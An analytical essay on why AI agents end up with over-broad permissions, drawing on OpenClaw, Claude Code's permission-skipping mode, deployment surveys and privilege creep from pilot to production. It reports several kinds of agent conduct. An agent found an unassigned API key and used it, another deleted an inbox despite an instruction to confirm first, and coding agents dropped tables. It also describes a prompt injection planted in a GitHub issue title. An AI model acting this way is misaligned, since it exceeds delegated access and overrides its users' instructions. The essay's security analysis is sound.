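The best-known example comes from Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer. In November 2025 he spent an hour connecting WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that he could message his computer from his phone. He added support for images in a few more hours. On a trip to Marrakesh he absent-mindedly sent the agent a voice message about a restaurant, and it answered even though he had not built support for voice messages.

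The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* describes how the agent handled an audio message that arrived as a file with no extension. The agent recognised the audio format from the start of the file and converted it with a program on the computer. It had no speech recognition software, but it found a key for OpenAI's service and sent the recording there.

A list of permissions written that morning would have left out transcription and probably the key. Steinberger was delighted, but a security team might have been less pleased, because the agent had found a credential nobody gave it for this task and used it to send its owner's recording to another company.

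The prototype became OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes it managing an inbox and calendar, running programs, browsing the web and connecting to chat apps, and says it is most useful when it has "complete access to your digital life". According to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, people also use it to book and check in for flights. At two months old it had over 114,000 stars on GitHub, which Willison found striking given how awkward it was to set up. A star is a bookmark, so the number of users may be much smaller.

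Steinberger also values the combinations that broad access makes possible. An agent that knows how he slept can adjust his gym workout, which a separate fitness app can't do without the same data. For him, the 190 pairs of permissions that the shop's developer would need days to check are part of the product. He prefers command-line programs to MCP tools for a similar reason. The model can chain commands, for example to pick one temperature out of a long weather report, and a single permission to run commands covers chains that nobody planned.

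Steinberger put an early version of his agent in a public chat with no sandbox, protected only by an instruction to listen to him. He says people understood the idea once they saw it working. Pressure from managers can't explain his choice, since he was building the project for fun and losing between $10,000 and $20,000 a month on it. The time needed to build limits may have played a part, because he says he hadn't built the sandbox yet.

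### Running without approval prompts

Many developers also let their agents act without asking. Claude Code has a setting, `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, that turns off its approval prompts. Steinberger told Fridman that every engineer he knows uses this setting or its equivalent, because nothing gets done otherwise.

In his 2025 post *Claude Code is my computer*, he estimated that running without permission prompts saved him an hour a day, and he reported no incidents in two months. He faulted Warp, a rival tool, for interrupting him to approve each command. He also made hourly backups, and said that Claude Code set up a new Mac from a backup in under an hour.

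By the 3/*n* rule, 60 days without an incident make a rate above one in 20 days unlikely. Even at that rate, he would save time overall as long as each incident took up less than 20 hours of his time. Restoring wiped files from an hourly backup should take far less. The risk of that kind of accident looks sensible to accept if his estimate of the time saved is right, but a backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked key.

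Other reports of the gains are less precise. The developer Armin Ronacher says that skipping prompts unlocks "a huge amount of productivity", according to Willison (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reports that Steinberger made more than 6,600 commits (saved changes to code) in January 2026. That count doesn't measure how much of the code was useful, and he was also running between four and ten agents at once. None of these accounts compares the same work done with broad and narrow access, which would be necessary to support the argument.

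### Does broader access make an agent more useful?

Most of those gains come from letting an agent act without asking, which is different from giving it broader access. In *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, Jim Fisher, a founding engineer at Granola, argues that a person who approves one harmless step after another will eventually approve a bad one. Companies give employees limited accounts, with limits enforced by the services, rather than approving every script they write. Fisher would do the same for agents and let them run anything within those limits without approval.

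He says that skipping prompts forces people to set up such limits, but Steinberger skipped them on his own Mac and relied on backups instead. Some developers do replace prompts with limits. In *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a developer gives Claude its own user account, which can change files only in its own and shared directories. The developer wanted to stop being "the limiting factor", and limiting the agent's access gave it more freedom to act. But the account also has keys to the cloud servers that run the developer's projects, so this setup may protect the laptop better than the live systems.

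The voice message is better evidence that broad access itself helps, because the agent needed things nobody had listed. But it used only the incoming file, a converter, an internet connection and one key. Access to Steinberger's email would not have helped. He could fairly reply that he didn't know this in advance, and that a later message might need the email.

For the shop, the value of extra access depends on which permission the agent gets. The quantities here are invented.

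| Extra permission | Tickets a day it helps with | Worst single misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an address with the courier | 20 | A stolen parcel |
| Issue refunds of any size | 2 | One very large payment |
| Export the customer list | 0 | A leak of every customer's details |
| Change the shop's bank account | 0 | The loss of a day's takings or more |

Usefulness is a good reason to give the agent the courier permission, but a weak reason to remove its refund limit. It is no reason to grant the other two permissions, although an administrator's key for each system would include all four.

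A limit also doesn't have to list tasks. Scientific American's writer describes a friend who plans to give OpenClaw a prepaid card with a $100 limit. Steinberger told Fridman he wants his agent to have a similar allowance of about $100 for solving problems. An agent with such a card could buy something nobody thought of, but could lose at most $100. A ban on changing the bank account would also leave unexpected tasks open, but as Saltzer and Schroeder described, such bans allow anything their author forgets to prohibit.

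Some OpenClaw users already limit the agent's access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of what users wrote about the agent, describes one who ran it on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Users described tasks that went well after such precautions. That counts against the claim that every limit takes away something important, although these users may not have noticed what they gave up.

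Broad access can also put people off. *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) found that people were more inclined to use OpenClaw if they thought it was personalised and better than the alternatives, and less inclined if they worried about privacy and risk. The study measured intention, so it can't show whether broader access got more work done. But an agent won't do much work if people are afraid to connect it to anything. One user in the delegation study, who was considering OpenClaw for a business, was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

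### Can users accept the risk for themselves?

Steinberger knew what could go wrong and kept backups, and most of the loss would have been his, so it is hard to object to his choice. Other users were less well placed to make it. He told Fridman that newcomers kept asking him what a terminal was. He told them not to use OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway. When he joined OpenAI in February 2026, he said he wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and Fortune (2026) reports that he thought this would need much more work on safety.

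Experts can misjudge the risk too. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security reports that it began quickly deleting her inbox, and that she ran to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the mail account enforced it.

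Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that other users had unintentionally left open to the internet. Anyone who found a misconfigured one could read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. Steinberger says he warned users in the documentation not to expose the panel.

In early 2026, an attacker put instructions in the title of a GitHub issue, and an AI system that sorted issues for the coding assistant Cline followed them. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. It installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on the computers of thousands of people who had not chosen it.

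Some of the risk comes from the same features that make an agent useful. Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can use the content to make the agent send out the data. An agent that answers email has to read private messages, including ones from strangers, and send replies. Removing any of these abilities would prevent it from doing much of its job. This supports the view that broad access makes an agent useful, but it also means that a user can't configure the agent to remove the risk without losing some of the benefit.

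Steinberger expects better models to help against prompt injection, though he accepts that nobody has solved it. He says that when strangers tried to trick his public bot, it laughed at them, and he warns users against cheap models, which are easier to fool. When Fridman suggested that smarter models might be harder to attack but able to do more damage, Steinberger agreed.

Even a personal agent puts other people's information at risk. Before OpenClaw, Steinberger loaded his WhatsApp messages into a model and asked what made a particular friendship meaningful. He says the answers moved his friends to tears. But the data included messages his friends had written, and they may not have been as willing as he was to put their information at risk.

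### When customers or colleagues bear the loss

Suppose broad access saves the shop £50 a day but adds a 1 in 1,000 daily chance of a leak that would cost the shop £20,000 and its customers a total of £200,000. The shop's expected loss is £20 a day, so broad access looks like a gain of £30 a day. Including the customers' losses raises the expected loss to £220 a day, which makes broad access a net loss of £170 a day. These numbers are invented, but the shop will tend to choose too much access whenever it keeps most of the savings and bears only part of the loss.

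Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent's actions should stay within what a person actually delegated, and that this person should be able to contest them afterwards. A customer who asks about a parcel has arguably delegated work on her own order, but she has not agreed to let the agent read her address when a stranger requests it in a ticket.

Customers may also benefit from broad access. The customer whose parcel went astray would probably want the agent to correct the address immediately. However, an agent with access only to her orders could also do that, without exposing other customers' orders.

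OpenClaw's developers don't claim that the argument for giving one user's agent broad access also applies to a group. In their security documentation, they assume that each installation has one trusted operator, or a group who trust each other. If a whole company can message a shared agent on Slack, any permitted sender can use the agent's tools and may be able to extract its files and credentials. The developers accept sharing within a single team if the agent does only business work and runs on a dedicated machine with dedicated accounts. These limits matter more since version 2.0, which changed the collaboration features as well as the installation process, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

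Steinberger makes the same distinction in his own use of agents. *Chancen der KI*, an interview in the Austrian magazine *trend*, reports that he gives his private agents a great deal of freedom but is much stricter at work. There, each agent has to give a second "guardian" agent a reason for actions such as sending files, and he checks more closely himself. The most prominent advocate of broad access therefore accepts tighter controls when his employer could bear the loss.

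### Would people use cheaper limits?

If people want broad access and aren't just avoiding writing permissions, they would leave narrow limits unused even when these take seconds to set up. OpenClaw could serve as a small test, because its documentation includes a "hardened baseline in 60 seconds" that users can copy and paste. This configuration blocks shell commands and denies the agent its file and automation tools, so it would also have blocked the steps that answered the voice message. Low uptake would fit the usefulness view, but it could also mean that few people read security documentation.

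OpenClaw's default is stronger evidence. As of May 2026, the agent could run commands on its host computer without approval, which the documentation called "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user's experience. The developers could have shipped a stricter setting with no extra work for users, so the effort of writing permissions doesn't explain the default. But the same page advised users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it later. A later version, OpenClaw's *Security*, says the product "ships with conservative defaults", but the defaults it lists mainly restrict who can contact the agent, for example with a pairing code for unknown senders, rather than which files the agent can open.

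Steinberger's guardian agent is evidence against the simple prediction that people who want broad access will ignore cheap limits. Money was no obstacle for him. TechRadar's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* reports that figure for a single month at OpenAI. He could have done without a guardian, but says it makes him more willing to "let the agent rip". Sometimes the working agent finds a simpler method that stays within the rules. The guardian reviews actions and doesn't necessarily narrow any credential, so he may have kept the agent's access just as broad.

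People who value breadth may therefore accept limits that cap the damage but refuse limits that rule out tasks. A company could test whether breadth is the reason for its agents' access by removing every permission they hadn't used for three months and recording which ones the agents' owners asked to have back, and for what. If nobody asked, breadth probably wasn't the reason. The company would have to be patient, though, because a personal assistant that does ten tasks a day would need a permission used in one task in 1,000 only about once every 100 days.

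## The view that this is ordinary misconfiguration and that careful deployments avoid it

The shop's refund agent may have an administrator's key because somebody copied a role from an older program or accepted a default setting, and nobody looked at it again. People who see the problem as ordinary misconfiguration argue that AI isn't to blame, because companies gave software far more access than it needed long before they had agents. They also argue that careful teams avoid the mistake and keep the agents they deploy within tight limits.

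### Unused permissions before agents

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* contains the best-known measurement, based on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations' cloud accounts. Identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. More than half could do anything to any resource, and more than 60% had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Programs, scripts and virtual machines outnumbered human users ten to one, and over 80% of these non-human identities were inactive.

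Other counts from the same period give similar results. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, which covers 209 million identities in 2023, puts use at 2%. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports a 2022 figure of 5.3% from Permiso, a cloud security company. Permiso also found that even the products companies buy to check their cloud settings for mistakes used only 11% of the permissions customers had granted them.

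Both companies sell security products, and Microsoft's 2023 report ends by inviting readers to try its permissions software. The 1% figure also sounds worse than it is. The big cloud platforms offer over 40,000 permissions between them, so even an administrator who used 400 different ones in three months would have used only 1%. If the average includes inactive identities, the active ones used about 2.5%. Some permissions that go unused for 90 days will also be needed in the next 90. Still, none of this justifies giving more than half of all identities complete access.

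These figures mostly describe a time before companies ran many agents, so agents can't have caused the excess. They do less to identify the actual cause, because engineers in 2021 also had deadlines and found permissions tedious to write. They do count against the explanation that engineers grant broad access to handle unexpected tasks, since a script that does the same thing every night doesn't need access for anything else.

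### Why nearly every GitHub workflow could change code

The 99.8% figure for over-privileged GitHub workflows comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. They collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. GitHub gave every workflow permission to change the repository's code unless the developer added a few lines setting different permissions. Only 900 workflows (0.2%) had those lines, and only 62% of those 900 were limited to reading.

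The 99.8% is therefore a count of people who left a default alone. Koishybayev and colleagues argued that software for testing and releasing code has to read the code and publish the result, but should almost never rewrite the code. That standard is sensible, but they didn't check what each workflow needed, so it will misjudge some. They found their repositories by looking for activity from the bot account that workflows use to act on GitHub, so their sample probably includes more workflows that need to write something than a random sample would.

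The developers also had little time to react. GitHub (2021) announced the permissions setting in April of that year, and the researchers searched activity only through July. Many developers may not have heard of the setting by then.

Comparing GitHub with its competitor GitLab suggests that the default mattered more than the tedium of listing permissions. GitLab's built-in equivalent did not let workflows change code by default, and a developer who wanted that had to set up a separate key. Developers using GitLab did the same work and were presumably no more careful, but their scripts started with less access.

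In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its old default "too permissive" and made read-only access the default for new organisations, but left existing ones unchanged. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that the default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access that they did not need. It released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions. The better default fixed the problem for new organisations with almost no effort, but older grants stayed until somebody changed them.

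### Amazon's argument that any tool could have done it

Amazon responded to press reports about the outage involving Kiro by blaming a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could occur with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is right as a description of how access control works, because a service checks the credential and not who is using it.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the role rather than the agent. "Could occur" also leaves open how often such an incident would occur with each kind of tool. But Amazon responded by introducing mandatory peer review for production access, which is consistent with its diagnosis.

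Calling a role misconfigured doesn't explain why it was too broad. An engineer rushing to meet a deadline would leave a misconfigured role behind, and so would one who gave up halfway through a list of permissions. Misconfiguration is a separate explanation only if careful companies avoid it while facing similar deadlines and using similar tools, so the evidence on deployed agents is important.

### What teams say about agents in production

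The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents had real users. Fourteen of these agents were in full production and six were in pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot.

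Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used fixed workflows, in which developers set the order of the tasks in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but can't add a fourth task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automated checks on the results.

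In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran at most 10 steps before needing user input, and 47% ran at most four. Sixty people answered that question, so even if the sample were random, the true value for the 68% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

The interviewed teams also described four ways to limit the damage an agent could do. The last column of the table gives a risk that each would leave. Only the final entry in that column comes from a team's account.

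| Limit | Teams | How it works | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent writes a bug report and a plan, and an engineer carries out the plan | The agent reveals confidential data |
| Sandbox or simulation | 3 | The agent changes a copy of the code, and the team merges the change after automated tests | The tests miss a bad change |
| Wrapper | 1 | The agent calls functions that the team wrote around its production tools | The wrapper allows a harmful call |
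| Roles that mirror the user's | 1 | The agent can open only what its user can open | The agent gets around the roles when tools or documents have conflicting permissions |

If the misconfiguration view is right, agents should have narrower access at companies that already controlled access well, and some of the interviews also fit this prediction. In five of the 20 cases, security and compliance requirements that the company had set up for older systems limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it.

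### Prototypes and deployed agents

Pan and colleagues also compared deployed agents with the full set of survey responses, which includes prototypes and research systems. Prototypes were more likely to run for tens of steps or to have no limit. They conclude that teams experiment with a lot of autonomy early on, then reduce it for deployment.

That may be right, but the comparison was between different systems and didn't follow any one of them over time. Perhaps the prototypes that ran freely never launched. Deployed agents would then look more restrained than prototypes even if no team had ever restrained an agent.

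The agents' data connections showed no such difference, with deployed systems drawing on much the same kinds of data as the full set. Pan and colleagues suggest that teams may set up their data connections while prototyping and carry them into production, making them more secure as they go. Only 43 people answered this question, including 29 with deployed systems, so the comparison rests on about 14 prototypes and other undeployed systems. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with less freedom to act also has less access.

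### What a limit on steps leaves open

None of the survey's 47 questions covered the agent's permissions or credentials. The 68% figure measures how long an agent runs alone, and an agent can do a lot of damage in ten steps. The refund agent needs about four steps to handle a ticket (read it, look up the order, issue the refund and reply), but with an administrator's key it could export the customer list in one step.

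The survey also asked about input from the "user", who isn't necessarily a supervisor. About 40% of the deployed agents mainly served customers outside the company. If the shop's agent answers a ticket and waits for the customer to reply, it stops after four steps, but that customer may have planted the instructions.

Read-only access is a stronger limit, but 69% of the deployed systems retrieved confidential or other non-public data, according to the roughly 29 people who answered. At most 11 of the 20 interviewed teams used any of the four limits in the table. The others may have relied on fixed workflows or human approval, or may not have mentioned the subject.

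Pan and colleagues' sample probably makes the field look more careful than it is. They started with teams they knew at large technology companies and worked outwards, and many of their survey respondents came through agent events and professional networks. A team whose agent had just deleted a customer's database would be less likely to accept an interview. The researchers relied on what teams told them and are now pursuing direct audits. They say the results are evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. In 1Password's larger survey, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access, which fits less well with the idea that careful limits are normal.

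I think the most important qualification is the study's own finding that teams put quality and correctness ahead of security. Teams said in interviews that security came more or less automatically from design choices such as read-only access. They had limited their agents mostly because the agents were unreliable. Those limits protect the company for now, but a team that restricts an agent because it makes mistakes has a reason to lift the restriction when a better model makes fewer. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

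### How much freedom users give agents

More recently, Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its public interface (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

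These numbers support the claim that most deployed agents have limits, but they are probably too favourable. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, and couldn't always distinguish real work from tests. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The 0.8% of actions classed as irreversible still amounts to about 8,000 in the sample. That percentage also covers only actions that agents took, so an agent that can delete a database but never has would add nothing to it. Microsoft's count would include that permission in the unused 99%.

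People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Some of that gap may exist because people who like working this way are more likely to keep using the product. The longest uninterrupted runs (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The typical run stayed at about 45 seconds.

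Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That can work well for code, which a developer can test before releasing it, but less well with a live payment key, because a refund goes through before anyone can stop it. Approving every action may not be much safer. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's requests, although many of those requests may have deserved approval.

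In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for a missing credential or permission. Some agents evidently start with too little access, and a person then has to choose between finding a key with narrow permissions and pasting in whichever key is available.

### Does an old fault matter more when an agent has the access?

Critics of the misconfiguration view can accept all the history and still argue that the same misconfiguration is more dangerous with agents, because agents act quickly and unpredictably.

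The point about speed is weaker than it looks. Suppose the shop's agent and a clerk can both issue refunds of any size, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per ticket of refunding far too much. The clerk, answering 40 tickets a day, makes this mistake about once in 250 working days, while the agent, answering 2,000, makes it about once every five days. But the shop would need 50 clerks to answer 2,000 tickets a day, and together they would make the mistake as often as the agent.

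The clerks wouldn't all make the same mistake at once. If a customer's trick works on one clerk, another may see through it, and the first will probably mention it to the others. A trick that works on the agent may work on hundreds more tickets before anyone checks.

Unpredictability is the stronger point. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess access has lasted so long partly because the people and programs that hold it rarely use it. Some evidence suggests that agents do use it. In a study of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents passed over an adequate tool for one with more privilege in over 30% of cases. Using a more powerful tool isn't harmful in itself, and the other five agents did it less often. But agents may use permissions that an ordinary program would have left idle.

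This objection is about how much harm broad access does. It doesn't show that companies grant that access for any new reason. Even if Amazon is right that any tool could have misused the role it was given, the company may still have more reason to narrow that role for an agent than for a script.

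## Does a pilot's access survive into production?

The shop's developer chose an administrator's key for a one-afternoon demonstration. The refund agent may still be using that key a year later without anyone having decided that it should, because at launch the team only sends the agent more tickets, and the key already works on those.

An executive at JumpCloud, which sells identity management, describes what usually happens to a pilot's access in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*. A team wants to prove that an agent is worth having, so it grants access through an existing service account or API key. The pilot then goes into production, "yet its original token stays active". An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine describes much the same pattern. Neither article measures how common it is.

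### The refund agent over a year

Suppose the agent's permissions develop like this.

| Stage | Permissions the agent uses | Permissions it has but doesn't use |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds | Export the customer list, change the shop's bank account |
| Pilot | Read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds, send replies, track parcels, read settlement reports | Export the customer list, change the shop's bank account, edit the accounts |
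| Launch | Same as in the pilot | Same as in the pilot |
| One year later | Read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds, send replies, track parcels, correct delivery addresses | Export the customer list, change the shop's bank account, edit the accounts, read settlement reports, issue vouchers |

The agent starts with two unused permissions and ends with five. Nobody at the shop does anything obviously reckless after the first afternoon.

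The demonstration key has no expiry date, so it works until somebody cancels it. An expiry date could have forced someone to decide whether to renew it, but many programs renew their credentials automatically, so the agent's access wouldn't necessarily have narrowed. If a certificate lasts 24 hours and renews every night, a stolen copy is much less useful, but the agent could still change the bank account on any day of the year.

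At launch, the developer copies the prototype's configuration file, including the key, to the shop's server. *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns about static tokens spread across several environments like this, because one leak exposes every agent that holds the token. Copies also make a key harder to replace. If the key is in five places and the developer has a 10% chance of forgetting each one, there is a 41% chance that cancelling the old key breaks something.

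The pilot agent needed to check whether a payment had settled. The nightly accounting program's service account could read the settlement reports, so the developer borrowed it, which also let the agent edit the accounting records. Some months later, the payment service began showing settlement on the order page, and the agent no longer needed the reports. But the shop couldn't delete the account because the accounting program still used it, and narrowing its permissions would have meant working out which ones that program needed. This kind of borrowing seems to be common. In a survey covered by ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents run under a human user's identity.

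In December the shop offers vouchers to customers whose parcels are late. The agent's first attempt to issue one fails, and somebody adds the permission within minutes because customers are waiting. The offer ends in January, but the agent keeps the permission. AWS describes teams that widen an agent's permissions after each refused call without asking whether the call was part of the agent's job. It calls the result "steady privilege creep that no single review catches".

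Then the developer moves to another team. Her account stays open because she still works for the company, so the agent keeps running as an administrator. If she had left, the shop would probably have closed her account, and the agent would have stopped working the same day. Her successor inherits a working agent but no record of why it has each permission.

Whoever takes over the agent has good reason to leave its access alone. Atwell reports that in 1Password's survey, 38% of respondents said their company had suffered a disruption or delay because of a credential problem, such as an expired or revoked key, and 34% said credentials had gone unreplaced or stayed active longer than intended. These answers cover all software identities, not only agents. Still, a person who removes a permission risks an immediate disruption that can be traced to her, while any harm from leaving it in place would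 come at some unknown date.

Access can also remain when a pilot never becomes a product. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a survey of 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, 31% of agent pilots had stalled indefinitely or ended. Cequence, which sells protection for agents and APIs, says many of these left working credentials behind, but doesn't say how many. A report that Token Security commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also found that companies were weak at shutting agents down properly.

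### What the surveys counted

A 1Password survey, run from 26 May to 3 June 2026, found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access. This is the most quoted figure on lingering access. About 500 of the respondents were developers, so if they were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 36% and 44%.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret because any access that outlasts a single task counts as persistent. The refund agent finishes about 2,000 tasks a day, so even a narrow key that expired at the end of the week would count. The figure is also weak evidence about production. According to Help Net Security, 46% of the developers in the survey had agents running in production. Since 40% and 46% add up to less than 100%, the developers who granted persistent access and those with agents in production could be entirely different people. The two groups surely overlap, but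 neither account reports by how much.

In another post, 1Password attributes the 40% to "technical employees" in general and adds that 53% give agents overly permissive access. The 53% figure concerns how broad the access is, which matters more here than how long it lasts. But "overly permissive" could mean anything from one unneeded read permission to an administrator's key.

1Password also found that agents reached unapproved data at 41% of organisations, and that they were "accessing roughly twice as much as they are approved to access". The second finding comes from comparing what respondents said about permitted and actual access, one kind of data at a time. If 20% said their company allowed agents to use HR records and 40% said agents could reach them, that would count as a doubling, even if no single agent had doubled its access. Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best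 guess about what agents reach, because so few companies can see it. A third of the IT and security staff did not know how many agents or other software identities their company had.

Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, covered by Help Net Security, addresses timing more directly. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. That figure covers all kinds of AI tools and doesn't show when, or whether, respondents later added the safeguards.

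The same survey helps explain why surplus permissions go unnoticed. While 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so at least 35% claimed the first ability but not the second. The developer's successor needs the second, because to remove the voucher permission safely, she has to know that the agent hasn't used it since January.

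Cequence Security found a similar gap. Ninety-four percent of its respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access, so at least 61% were confident without having limited access in this way. Cequence describes the rest as running agents on broad standing permissions "reviewed periodically, rarely reviewed, or never reviewed at all". This group combines companies that should be counted separately, since those that review permissions periodically are doing what most security guidance recommends, while others have never reviewed them.

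### Two deleted tables

One case shows how people can notice an agent's access and still have no reason to change it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because the prompts kept interrupting their work. The developers' environments also contained credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran commands that deleted production tables.

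Both were scratch tables that the developer had created shortly before and planned to rebuild. The company lost no production data and didn't treat the deletions as security incidents, because they were authorised and did no harm.

That was a fair verdict on the two commands, but a team can close both alerts without changing the access. Nothing in the setup distinguished scratch tables from important ones. The "CVE" in the title is the public catalogue of flaws in software products, where each flaw gets a number and normally a fix from the supplier. An agent's excessive access gets neither, because every component is working as designed. Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams open a record for the access itself and keep it open until somebody narrows the access, adds a check, or accepts the risk for a fixed period with a named owner. For this team, the remedy would be read-only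 access to production by default, temporary permission for anything more, and separate authorisation before any command that changes the database's structure. Somebody would then have to retest all three developers' setups, because going without further deletions wouldn't prove that deletion had become impossible.

The three work for Bluebear Security, and they reconstructed the case from agent settings, session records and database logs that they can't release. They say it doesn't show how common the problem is. It also involves development tools reaching into production, not a prototype that became a product. But it fits the idea that companies grow comfortable with access that hasn't hurt them. The company had two clear warnings, and each came with proof that nothing bad had happened.

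### Following one agent

None of these surveys tracked the same agent from pilot to production. Each questioned people about their company once, and respondents are unlikely to know what a particular agent could do months earlier. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, which appears to cover the Cequence survey, reports that 47% of organisations can't reliably list all the agents they have deployed. Vendors can also get publicity from a single survey, whereas a study that followed agents would take a year or more and require companies to share records they would rather keep private.

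Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* makes the most direct claim, stating that most agents in production on Amazon's Bedrock service still use the role they were built with. Sonrai gives no count and sells software for managing cloud permissions, so the claim shows only what one vendor believes.

A proper study would enrol agents at their first demonstration and copy their permissions from the access-control system at each stage, without relying on anyone's memory. Let *D* be the set of permissions at the demonstration, *Y* the set a year later, and *U* the permissions in *Y* that the agent has used in the past three months. Two numbers would then answer most of the question:

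- the share of the prototype's permissions that survived, |*D* ∩ *Y*| / |*D*|
- the share of current permissions that the agent doesn't use, 1 − |*U*| / |*Y*|

The refund agent kept all five of its original permissions, so the first number is 100%. It now has 11 permissions and doesn't use five of them, so the second number is 45%. The first number alone would mislead, because the agent needs three of the five original permissions.

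The researchers would have to record credentials separately from permissions, because a team might replace the developer's key with one that allows all the same things, or keep the old key and narrow what it allows. Only narrowing the permissions reduces the harm a bad call can do. The researchers would also want to weight permissions by consequence, since a count would give changing the bank account the same weight as tracking a parcel. They should record who granted each permission and why, to help distinguish the effect of deadline pressure from that of the tedium of writing permissions.

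Such a study would need only about 92 randomly selected agents to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that keep their original credential. If 31% of pilots fail, as in the Cequence survey, the researchers would need to start with about 135. They should also keep checking whether the failed pilots' credentials still work. Random selection would be the hard part, because the companies that agreed to take part would probably be those with the least to hide.

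### Careful agents with careless keys

The survey figures seem hard to reconcile with the interview study by Pan and colleagues, in which most deployed agents followed short, fixed routines and several could only read data. Some of the difference arises because Pan and colleagues mostly describe agents that had already reached real users, while the developers in 1Password's survey answered about anything they use at work, including coding assistants and experiments.

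Another difference is that Pan and colleagues asked how many steps an agent takes, while the security companies asked what it can access. Both sets of findings could accurately describe the refund agent, which stops after about four steps but has an administrator's key.

Access to a company's most important systems also seems to be less common. Check Point (2026), a security vendor, found that 64% of organisations had agents in a pilot or in production, "including 12% with privileged access to core systems". If the 12% is a share of all organisations, about one in five of those with agents had given them such access. The other four in five may have underestimated what their agents can reach, as Cequence's confident respondents probably did. Even so, the figure suggests that many agents have credentials that last too long or allow slightly too much, but far fewer have administrator-level access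 to core systems.

The most likely explanation for both sets of results is that teams tend to restrict an agent's behaviour before launch, because erratic behaviour is visible and embarrassing, but pay less attention to its credentials, because those cause no trouble at launch. No study has yet examined both the behaviour and the credentials of the same agents.

### The review before production

Launch is an obvious moment to check an agent's access. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance* sets out five stages for an agent: development, pilot, production, deprecated and decommissioned. ("SME" stands for subject-matter expert.) AWS recommends written criteria, required approvals and tests for every move between stages, so that "stage changes are decisions rather than drift". It also recommends giving each agent a named owner and an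 entry in a register, and automatically revoking its permissions when it retires.

AWS defines a pilot as limited production use, so the refund agent first handles real money when the pilot starts, and a review held at full launch comes a couple of months late. AWS asks teams to set permissions through a standard process before an agent handles any production traffic. For the shop, that would mean replacing the administrator's key before the first clerk uses the agent.

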